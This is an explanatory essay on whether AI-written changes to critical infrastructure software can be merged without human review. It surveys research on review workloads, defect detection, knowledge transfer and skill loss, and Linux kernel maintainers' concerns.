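# Merging AI-written changes to critical infrastructure software without human review

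## What merging without human review means, and why teams want it

Merging without human review means accepting a change into a program's shared code before any person other than the author has read it. Most professional software teams ask for that second reader. But AI systems now write much of the new code at many companies, and they write it faster than people can read it, so some teams have begun to let programs and AI models decide which changes to accept. Opinions about the practice are much stronger than the evidence for them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe two imagined futures, one where people stay involved in every review and one where AI agents merge changes with no people involved, and judge that both "remain rooted in folk wisdom". The disagreement matters most for software that power supply,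 banking or hospital care depends on.

### The path of a single change

A program is a set of instructions written as text in a programming language, in anywhere from one file to many thousands. A team keeps one shared copy of that text. Suppose a bank's payment program rejects every transfer to a person whose name contains an apostrophe. An engineer, or an AI system acting on an engineer's request, edits a few lines in a private copy to fix the problem. That edit, with a short description of its purpose, is called a change. Programmers also call it a patch, a diff or a pull request, depending on their tools.

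Automated tests usually come next. A test is a small program that runs the edited code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. For example, a test might transfer ten pounds to Ms O'Brien and check that her balance rises by ten pounds. A large program may have thousands of tests, most of them for older features, and these show whether the repair has broken something else. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

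Then a colleague reviews the change. The reviewer sees the deleted lines beside the new ones and comments on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and the reviewer accepts the change, rejects it or waits for another version. Newman and colleagues explain that this routine developed as a lighter substitute for code inspection, in which people with assigned roles met to go through a program together. Teams use review to find defects, and also to spread knowledge of the code.

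Once a reviewer approves a change, the author or a program merges it, which means adding it to the shared copy of the code. Everyone else's work then builds on it. If the change turns out to be faulty, the team can revert it by merging another change that undoes it.

Release is a separate step from merging, in which the team turns the shared code into a running program and installs it on the machines that serve customers. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this in stages. New code goes to a small group of machines first, and engineers watch the logs and other measurements and roll it back if something looks wrong. A merged change may also wait weeks for the next scheduled release, or go out switched off until somebody turns it on. A team that stops having a person review changes before the merge therefore keeps whatever checks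 it has between merge and release. The protection those checks give varies a good deal, because some teams release every merged change automatically within minutes, so their decision to merge is in practice the decision to release.

### Two senses of critical infrastructure software

In the narrower sense, critical infrastructure software means programs that directly run an essential service, such as the control system of an electrical substation or the ledger of a bank. When such a program fails, the service stops or goes wrong.

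The wider sense includes shared components that many such services rely on. The standard example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which allocates memory and processor time to other programs and communicates with the hardware. Linux runs most cloud servers and much industrial equipment. The Civil Infrastructure Platform, a project that had been running for nearly ten years when the Linux news site LWN.net covered it in its *Leading items*, aims to maintain Linux for such equipment over long periods. A cloud platform fits both senses because it is an essential service itself and other essential services run on it.

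A bank that merges a faulty change to its own payment program can see the damage and reverse the change within hours. By contrast, kernel maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the kernel, merge changes for operators they have never met, who install new versions months or years later. That delay gives others time to find a fault, but once a fault has spread, no single team can withdraw it.

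### How far people can step back

Teams can take people out of the process by degrees:

1. AI writes a change, and a person reads and approves it before the merge.
2. AI also reviews the change, and a person still approves it before the merge.
3. The change merges once automatic checks have passed, and a person reads it afterwards.
4. People set the rules and write the specifications, and nobody reads individual changes.

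The Linux kernel project combines AI review with human approval. In March 2026, Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko, an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) presents it as a reviewing service, and human maintainers still decide what to merge. Meta's pipeline, RADAR, goes further by letting some low-risk changes merge before a human reads them and others without any human reading them. The most automated arrangement is what *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls a "lights-off" software factory, in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no supervision. The software company StrongDM forbids human review in its instructions to its AI agents, while the security foundation OWASP and the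 Linux distribution Debian require human review of every change.

"Merging without human review" means merging a change without waiting for a person to read it, whether an engineer reads it the next morning or nobody ever does. People can still be involved when an automated pipeline makes the merge decision. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where people sample and audit the system's decisions and closely read only the changes whose failure would have serious consequences.

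Nearly every statistic on the subject depends partly on whether to count an engineer as an independent reviewer when they ask an AI agent for a change, read the result and merge it. The engineer did not write the code, but wanted it merged and may share whatever misunderstanding went into the request. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written changes in open-source projects get more independent review than human-written ones if the engineer counts as a reviewer, and less if not. Treating the engineer as the author better fits the purpose of a second reader.

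### Why the queue grew

Directors of engineering began to describe review, rather than coding, as the bottleneck around January 2026, when newer models started to write more and better code at most companies, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, over a year, significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. If both figures describe the same body of work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, though Adams and colleagues do not say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

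The most detailed record of what a company does next is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within twelve months, and the firm reached it in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 changes in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. To estimate how much AI contributed, the study compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes influences that everyone shared, such as holidays or pressure from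 the target. Because developers chose whether to adopt the tools, the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The firm coped mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers also wrote comments on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without any comment stayed at around half.

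Little seemed to go wrong after the merge. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers when they took up AI. Reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, but all changes together grew by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and claim no more than that. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change, and their data include no production incidents, the failures in running services that companies record and investigate. The study also compares developers before and after they adopted AI, rather than randomly assigning changes to be reviewed by a human or not, so the results don't show what human reviewers would have caught. Faults in a customer-support product also usually do far less harm than faults in a substation.

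Other firms responded in nearly the opposite way. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies with a similar before-and-after design. They found that after AI agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a later version of their paper, from November, which covers 655 firms. At those firms, the number of changes rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, while bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

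Woodruff concludes that the delay shows review is working, since more code of lower quality came in but the number of bugs did not rise. This is plausible, and the growth in requests for revision supports it. But the bug count would also stay flat if much of the extra reading turned up matters of style, and the data contain no incidents that could distinguish the two explanations. The comparison with He and colleagues shows that merging without review is a choice, because many companies facing the same increase in code moved people to review instead.

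Human review limits how much software teams can ship, which explains the pressure to remove it. In a simulation that Woodruff reports from the same paper, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A model's five-year projection in this field deserves little weight as a forecast, but managers will notice the gap. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different method. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a measure of how readily one can replace the other. A value that low means that extra AI work adds little unless human work grows too.

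Adding an AI reviewer while still requiring human approval may not shorten the queue. In a survey of 2,590 developers by Newman and colleagues, those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, though this may be because the teams with the worst backlogs adopted the tools first. If a person must approve every change, changes can't merge faster than people can approve them, so teams that want to merge faster next drop the approval requirement.

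Teams sometimes stop reviewing changes without deciding to. Osmani cites figures covering 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, merges with no review at all rose by 31.3%, apparently because reviewers fell behind. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, and only 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

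Agarwal and colleagues found that in open-source projects, the share of merged AI-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the long-standing rate for changes that people wrote. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports that AI-written changes were reviewed less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Companies have a strong commercial reason to abandon human review, but they have acted on it to very different degrees, and there is no single trend away from review.

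### A question that evidence can answer

Every way of merging code carries some risk, so the safety of merging without human review has to be judged by comparison. For a given class of changes to a given piece of software, evidence could settle whether an automated merge pipeline would cause more harm than the human review those changes now receive.

Merging without human review should be compared with review as people actually practise it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, reviewers often approved changes without comment, and a pipeline could match that without matching a careful expert. The comparison should also include delay. Even in 2026, one in ten of the firm's changes that received a commented human review took about 73 hours or longer from first edit to merge. If a change fixes a security hole, the hole stays open during that time.

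A fair comparison between automatic merging and human review has to use the same class of changes for both. A pipeline that merges only spelling corrections will show fewer failures than the people who review everything else, even if it is much worse at catching errors. The cleanest test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for automatic merging to human reviewers and track both halves after release.

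Deciding what to count is harder. Reverts are common and appear quickly, but many undo harmless mistakes. Production incidents are closer to what operators fear, but they are so rare that a short trial may record none in either half. They also vary so much in severity that fewer incidents could still do more damage, so the relevant quantity is the frequency of failures multiplied by the harm each one does. Neither measure counts latent defects, which are faults in running software that do nothing until particular conditions occur, possibly years after the trial ends.

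## How many defects human reviewers catch

An automated merge pipeline has to catch defects at least as well as the reviewers it replaces, but their performance is hard to measure. Researchers have compared heavily and lightly reviewed parts of a program after release, and they have planted known defects in a change and counted how many reviewers find. Neither method has produced a detection rate that applies across different kinds of software, and the best-known result has held up poorly.

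### Review and defects after release

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and two smaller libraries for graphics and image analysis. They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects that developers fixed in it during the six months after a release. They used regression to estimate how that count varied with the share of changes reviewed, controlling for factors such as the component's size and earlier defects.

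In two of the four releases, components with a larger share of reviewed changes had fewer defects. For a typical component of Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one defect when the reviewed share fell below 60%, and at least two when it fell below 6%. Participation in review also mattered among components where every change had a review on record. If authors alone had approved 84% or more of the changes to a Qt 5.0 component, the model predicted up to five extra defects. These numbers are imprecise because the study rounded every fraction of a predicted defect up to a whole one.

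The raw counts are less clear. In Qt 5.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had defects after release, compared with 23% of the rest. In Qt 5.1 the gap was wider, 11% compared with 35%, but the regression for that version found no significant effect of review coverage after allowing for other differences between components.

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. Models without review measures fitted about as well or better. For Qt 5.0, removing them lowered the share of variation explained from 62% to 61%. The review measures that seemed to matter changed from release to release and with the analyst's choice among overlapping variables. Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the measures depended on one another and found no direct link between review and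 later defects. Files with many past defects tended both to receive changes without discussion and to have more defects later, so thin review may partly result from defect-prone code. They discussed the result with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones do. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review* (Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, 2016) also found no relationship between the earlier measures and defects at Sony Mobile, although measures adapted to the company's process did show one.

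These studies mostly compare thorough review with hurried review. About 98% of the changes in Qt 5.0 were reviewed, and Chrome requires a review for every change. The studies therefore contain too little unreviewed code to show what happens when a team stops reviewing, and they don't support the conclusion that reviewers catch nothing.

### Planted defects and large changes

Experiments measure detection more directly, because the experimenters know which defects are there. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) tested whether splitting a change into smaller ones helps reviewers. The 14 reviewers in its control group found 20 defects in total, about 1.4 each. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two unrelated faults in a change to test whether a file's position in the list affects what reviewers find. The experimenters wrote the change from scratch so that no participant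 would know the code, and kept it to five files because more people would have given up on a longer review.

The results of such experiments apply best to reviewers who don't know the code and are reading small, self-contained changes. A kernel maintainer may have known the surrounding code for ten years, which should help. But the worst defects often lie in how a change interacts with code it doesn't touch, and these experiments leave those defects out.

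*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared real reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with ones that missed one. Nine factors separated the two groups. The best predictor was the number of directories a change touched, with reviewers more likely to miss the defect when there were more directories. Reviewers did better when they took longer and when they had reviewed the same file before. Because the study selected both successes and failures for comparison, it can't show what share of security defects reviewers catch overall. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also reports fewer defects in general after release when reviewers had more experience and knew the project better.

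The baseline therefore varies widely within a single company. A pipeline might easily match a newcomer who skims a change across twenty directories but fall well short of an expert who spends an hour on one familiar file.

### Ten years of kernel mail

Linux kernel developers send proposed changes to public mailing lists, where other developers review them by replying. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) examined the list for memory management, the part of the kernel that divides a machine's memory among programs. They sampled 100 discussion threads from each year between 2015 and 2025 and report that 73.87% of proposed patches went unreviewed, meaning that nobody had replied to them by November 2025.

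The figure covers proposals, many of which never enter the kernel because the author sends a new version or a maintainer drops them, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of this code entered the kernel unread. In a closer sample from 2024, only 21.5% of patches needed work that only maintainers can do, such as merging or dropping them.

Someone may also have read a patch that received no reply. Developers often send a large piece of work as a series of patches, and a reviewer may answer one message for the whole series. The 2024 sample suggests that this happened often. It had 1,633 patches in 228 threads, about seven per thread, and people replied to 69.7% of the threads within five hours, but 53.2% of the patches had no reply of their own. A maintainer can also read a patch, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing to the list. The study did not compare later defects in answered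 and unanswered patches, so it does not estimate how many defects the replies prevented.

Replies in kernel reviews are more often about design than about bugs or security. In a smaller sample of 20 replies a year, people wrote 92.7% of the replies and automatic tools wrote the rest. Of all replies, 40.0% were mainly about design and 11.8% about style, and Lin and colleagues highlight the combined figure of 51.8%. Another 8.2% were mainly about bugs or security, and most of the rest were casual remarks or about email etiquette. By contrast, developers at Microsoft had complained to the researchers Bacchelli and Bird in 2013 that reviews often focused on minor logic errors at the expense of design.

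The 8.2% probably understates how often kernel reviewers find defects, because the design category included corner cases. One reply in that category was about a memory barrier, an instruction that stops a processor from reordering its reads and writes, that works only alongside particular operations. A wrong barrier is a typical latent defect, because the code behaves correctly until two processors access the same data at an unlucky moment. The 7.3% for tools is an equally poor measure of how many defects tools find, because authors who run a checker before posting can fix faults without anyone sending an email.

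### How people review AI-written changes

Studies of AI-written changes also can't detect people who read a change without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. About 61% had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and a person visibly took part in about 16%. In projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, people visibly took part at nearly the same rate, 30.1% for AI-written changes and 30.8% for human-written ones. Their comments differed more. About a quarter of those on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written changes.

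Other studies find more scrutiny of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human-written changes, although they merged faster. The difference between studies may depend on whose name is on the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors commented more on merged changes that an AI had produced alone, while 79.0% of merged changes that a person produced with AI received no outside review or comment.

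Estimates of the share merged with no human reviewer also vary widely. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 44.3% of 230 AI-written changes merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, about three times the rate that Agarwal and colleagues found for early 2026 in a different set of projects. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for changes from OpenAI's Codex and 4.3 hours for changes from Cursor, another coding agent. People reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's changes. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so human review may be weakening even in projects where more changes receive it.

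A recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers that builds credit-analysis software. From 3 October 2026, the company required an approval from someone other than the author before any merge into its main code. Excluding routine updates by bots, all 263 merges over the next two weeks had one. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had personally made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which.

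On 14 October one Bashi engineer approved eight linked changes, totalling 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, within ten minutes. McIntosh and colleagues treated reviews faster than 200 lines an hour as hasty, and at that speed the set would take more than six and a half hours. The engineer may have read some of it earlier, and AI agents drafted reviews of this kind for the engineer to check, but nobody can establish how much a person read. One of the two engineers told Manji, who is also their manager, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

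Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announces an AI reviewer that the company sells, reports that many changes are skimmed rather than read closely. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that AI-written code was more redundant and that reviewers felt better about approving it.

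### Whether a weak filter is worth keeping

If reviewers skim much of what they approve, removing them might do little harm. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that people reviewing everything agents write cannot keep up with them and provide no meaningful assurance. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, makes the milder claim that reading every line was never "the most effective way to validate a change".

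The argument is reasonable for an average defect, but a few defects cause most of the harm. Suppose 100 defects reach review. One would cost £10 million, and the other 99 would cost £1,000 each. A reviewer who catches a third of the small ones and always misses the large one prevents £33,000 of damage. Another reviewer misses every small one but has a 5% chance of catching the large one, and so prevents £500,000 of damage on average. The second reviewer looks useless if judged by the number of defects caught, which averages one in 2,000.

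A low catch rate therefore isn't enough to decide whether to keep a reviewer. McIntosh and colleagues gave every defect the same weight, as most such studies do. The Chromium OS reviews and the kernel's memory-barrier reply show that reviewers catch some highly damaging defects, but none of these studies measured how detection varies with the damage a defect would do, which is the most important figure for critical infrastructure software.

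The value of human review also depends on what the other checks would have caught anyway. Both engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review had made a difference when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them found a test that had passed the automatic checks but failed in three out of five runs on the engineer's own machine. Review added little when it only repeated those checks. Two people at one start-up are thin evidence, but their answers suggest that a pipeline could replace much routine approval with little loss and still lose the reviews that catch defects other checks miss. Defects that reviewers do catch can also be merged anyway. The engineer who found the failing test approved two changes on condition that someone fix a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid, but the merge rules treated both as ordinary approvals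 and the changes merged without the fix.

Review may also prevent defects before a reviewer sees the code, if authors take more care when they expect someone to read it. Studies of released software can't separate this effect from the defects reviewers catch, and experiments with planted defects exclude it because the experimenters write the faulty code. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic still expects its engineers to understand every line their agents write. An Anthropic staff member said that nothing else would truly prevent unknown security vulnerabilities and let engineers respond quickly to incidents, but this explanation doesn't measure the policy's effect. Expecting a review could also make authors check their code less, because they count on the reviewer.

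This uncertainty complicates the trial in which a company sends a random half of eligible changes to human reviewers. Authors would not know which changes would be reviewed, so they would take the same care over all of them. If they are more careful because someone might review their work, the unreviewed half would have fewer defects than code written after the company had abolished review. To measure the difference, the company would have to tell some teams in advance that nobody would review their changes, and then compare the defects in those changes with the defects in other teams' changes.

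## What review does for understanding and for the community

A pipeline could catch every defect that human reviewers catch and still leave a project worse off, because people also learn a program by reviewing changes to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers who read each other's changes learn how the program works and how it is changing.
2. They need that knowledge when the program fails in a way nobody planned for, or when they must redesign it.
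3. Newcomers acquire it partly by reviewing alongside people who already have it, and some of them go on to become maintainers.
4. A project that stops reviewing therefore loses, over the years, the people who can repair and steer it, even if no extra defect gets through.

Losing the understanding that engineers gain from review might only slow development of a photo-sharing app, but for a power grid's control system it could mean a long outage while engineers work out how their own software behaves. Researchers have documented reasonably well that engineers learn from review. There is less evidence that losing this learning slows repairs, and it comes mostly from case histories and other industries.

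### What reviewers learn

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) is the best-known study of why programmers review code. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 people as they reviewed changes, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In each survey group, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. Only 8% of programmers and no managers put knowledge transfer first, though 38% of programmers ranked it among their top three reasons. Yet 16 of the 17 interviewees brought up learning, although the interviewers had prepared no question about it. One manager wanted review to produce "backup developers" for parts of the program that only one or two experts understood.

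The comments matched the stated reasons poorly. The largest share, 29%, concerned improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines, followed by questions and answers about what a change did and why. About 14% concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Only 12 of the 570 comments directed an author to something to read, but counting comments misses what reviewers learn by studying a change, because a reviewer who understands it has no reason to write a comment saying so.

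Bacchelli and Bird also found that knowledge of the code makes for better reviews. In their survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they generally described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. In the Chromium OS study, too, reviewers did better on files they had reviewed before. If reviewing builds familiarity and familiarity improves reviewing, a team that lets a pipeline merge its easy changes may get worse at judging the hard ones that still go to people. None of these studies tested that directly, and the survey figures are opinions, but the effect is plausible enough that a team should watch for it.

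For *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed the early employee who had introduced code review at Google. The employee's main aim was to make programmers write code that others could understand, since future engineers would learn from it. The employee also wanted more than one person to know each piece of code, so that the knowledge would stay when somebody left. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. The researchers also surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change. All of them called review at Google valuable, though only two said that the comments on that change had found a bug.

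Sadowski and colleagues used the company's records of about nine million reviewed changes to get a rough measure of what people learn. They counted the distinct files that engineers had edited, reviewed or both. Engineers had seen clearly more files than they had edited, so reviewing exposed them to code they would not otherwise have opened. Engineers in their first year also received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. The researchers suggest that reviewers need to ask fewer questions as an author gets to know the code.

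Both measures have weaknesses. An engineer can open a file without understanding it, and comments may fall because reviewers defer to senior colleagues or because the people who drew the most criticism have left. Still, this exposure seems to take Google's engineers little time, since they spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review. They were least satisfied with reviews of very small changes, such as a single word or two lines. An experienced engineer probably learns little from reading such changes, and a team could stop asking for those reviews without losing much.

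### Knowledge that documents leave out

A company might hope to replace this learning with good documentation. The Danish computer scientist Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that documentation can't do the job. On this view the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, and the code and its documents are secondary. Naur called the understanding a "theory", borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used it for the knowledge someone needs to do a thing and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can:

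- say which real-world activity each part of the program serves;
- say why each part is written as it is;
- see how best to fit in a new demand, by recognising which existing features it resembles.

In Naur's main example, one group had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, detailed documentation and notes on the design. It sent its plans to the original group for review. In several major cases, the original programmers saw at once that a plan ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the documentation discussed at length. These plans relied on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, so they proposed neat alternatives within the existing structure.

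Later, other programmers took over the extended compiler without such guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless. This could have happened even if none of the additions contained a defect. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that produce correct behavior, but only some of these fit the program's design. Automatic tests check what a program does, so a pipeline that relied on them would accept a long series of changes that do not fit the design, and the program would become steadily harder to repair.

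Another of Naur's cases is closer to critical infrastructure. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production in real time. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on the system full-time for years, starting at the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly had difficulties that the fault-finders resolved easily.

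Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had dissolved. A dead program may run and give useful results for years, and people notice the problem only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and write another. He held that new programmers have to work closely with people who already hold the theory.

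Two anecdotes can't show that relearning a program is strictly impossible, and programmers do take over abandoned code and learn enough to fix it. But relearning a large program is slow, and an outage is a bad time to start. Newcomers can also work with experts outside review, by writing code with them or joining them when they investigate a failure, but in many teams only review happens every day.

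AI may also weaken part of Naur's case. If agents can rewrite a program with little effort, discarding one that nobody understands becomes much less drastic. Starting over might suit a bank's internal reporting tool, but it would suit the Linux kernel far less, because thousands of operators depend on details of the existing code's behavior, including some that nobody wrote down.

### Skills that lapse without practice

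Industries that automated earlier have met a version of the same problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate everything they can and leave a person to take over when the automation fails. That person is badly prepared. Manual skill fades without use. People gain knowledge by acting and seeing the result, and they recall it well only if they use it often. An operator who has not been running the plant also lacks a current picture of it. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

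The damage may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators who now supervised them. Their successors would have no experience of running a plant by hand. A software team that ends human review today is in a similar position. Its engineers learned the code while people still reviewed changes, so the first years without review may look better than the later ones.

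Bainbridge also observes that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. An engineer who reads only the changes that a pipeline does not merge will see the most difficult ones without having followed the hundreds of easy ones that altered the surrounding code.

The comparison has limits, because a plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas a programmer can often revert a change first and study it afterwards. Bainbridge similarly recommends automatic shutdown for plants wherever it is simple and cheap. But reverting the most recent change won't fix a latent defect introduced five years ago.

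Two of Bainbridge's remedies carry over to software fairly well. The first is to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A software team could send people a random share of the changes its pipeline is ready to merge, for them to review. The second is practice on simulators, which for programmers would mean drills on a copy of the system. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because it gives people the least practice. If so, a team would have to put part of the time it saves by ending review into drills.

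Asking people to watch the pipeline is a poor substitute. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. This counts against plans like the one in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), which would have reviewers supervise AI agents and keep people at the main decision points to preserve judgment, accountability and the team's understanding. The plan is untested, and the paper lists excessive trust in automation among its open problems. If the people at those decision points mostly click through summaries, they are in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators.

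The most direct evidence on programmers concerns writing code with AI rather than reviewing it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One group had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The quiz tested whether they could read code, find errors and understand how the library worked, but not whether they could write code.

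According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill an engineer needs most during an outage. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the result.

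The scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious or more able.

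The experiment lasted about an hour, used an assistant built on the now outdated GPT-4o, and tested people minutes after the task. It can't show what happens to an engineer over five years. It is also only indirectly relevant to review. When agents write most of a team's code, the engineers lose much of what they used to learn by writing it, and reading changes becomes their main contact with the code. A team that also stops reading changes is in nearly the same position as the participants who delegated everything.

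Longer-term studies have not yet settled the matter. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of users practised in a different style from earlier ones. The difference was consistent with AI assistance, but the paper could not establish that AI caused it and relied on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for that link.

### Who will maintain the kernel next

Linux kernel developers argued in 2026 about how AI agents would affect newcomers. Daniel Borkmann, a maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, asked how newcomers would learn. Jonathan Corbet, the editor of LWN.net and maintainer of the kernel's documentation, warned of losing the "bottom rung" for new contributors. Alexei Starovoitov, another BPF maintainer, replied that agents make contributing easier.

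A first contribution to a project like the kernel is often a corrected comment or the removal of unused code. A maintainer replies, the newcomer revises the patch, and after enough of these exchanges the newcomer starts to comment on other people's patches. A cautious team would automate these small changes first, because they can do the least harm. But a newcomer may learn how the project works by sending a spelling fix, even if the maintainer learns nothing from reading it. A risk score doesn't include that benefit, since it estimates only the chance that a change will cause an incident.

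Starovoitov's reply still deserves weight. The kernel is notoriously hard for newcomers to contribute to, and an agent can help people who would otherwise have given up produce a working patch. If many more people arrive, the project could end up with more future maintainers even if a smaller share of newcomers learn the code well. The outcome depends on how they use the agents. Those who ask questions may learn about as much as earlier newcomers did, judging by Shen and Tamkin's participants, while those who just pass an agent's patch to the mailing list may learn almost nothing. The Google and Microsoft studies don't help here because neither tracked which newcomers became maintainers.

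More contributions also need more reviewers. Tom's Hardware reported on 11 November 2026 that Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead Linux kernel reviewer, was giving up that work because of the volume of poor AI-written patches and the shortage of people to deal with them (*Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). "Nowadays it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more", Stoakes said, adding that the problem was only beginning.

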